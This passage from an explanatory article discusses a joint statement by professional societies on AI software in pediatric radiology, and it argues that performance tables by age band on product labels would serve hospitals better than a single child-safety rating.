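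Specialists in children's imaging have made more modest requests. *AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety*, a joint statement by several professional societies, asks for child-specific labelling and for safety ratings inspired by those for films and video games. It also asks developers to report performance by age group, sex, ethnicity and region, and recommends periodic licence renewals and pilot tests in each hospital before wider use. Regulators could make the risk assessments behind the ratings compulsory.

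The figures by age would be more useful than the rating. A film's age rating means the film is suitable for everyone above that age, but software can work well at 15, badly at eight and well again at 40. If a single rating for "children" were based mostly on results from teenagers, it could reassure a hospital that mostly treats toddlers. A short table on the label, with the number of patients tested and the error rate in each age band, would avoid this. If the table for the boy's software had shown that no patients aged six to eleven were tested, his doctor might have checked the dose.

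Many of those rows will be uncertain because the numbers are small. The statement suggests shared registries of images for rare diseases, in line with the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for reusing medical records in research and development. Most of the scheme's rules on reuse start to apply in March 2029. Until then, hospitals that treat children could at least ask for the age table in their purchasing contracts, since this needs no new law.
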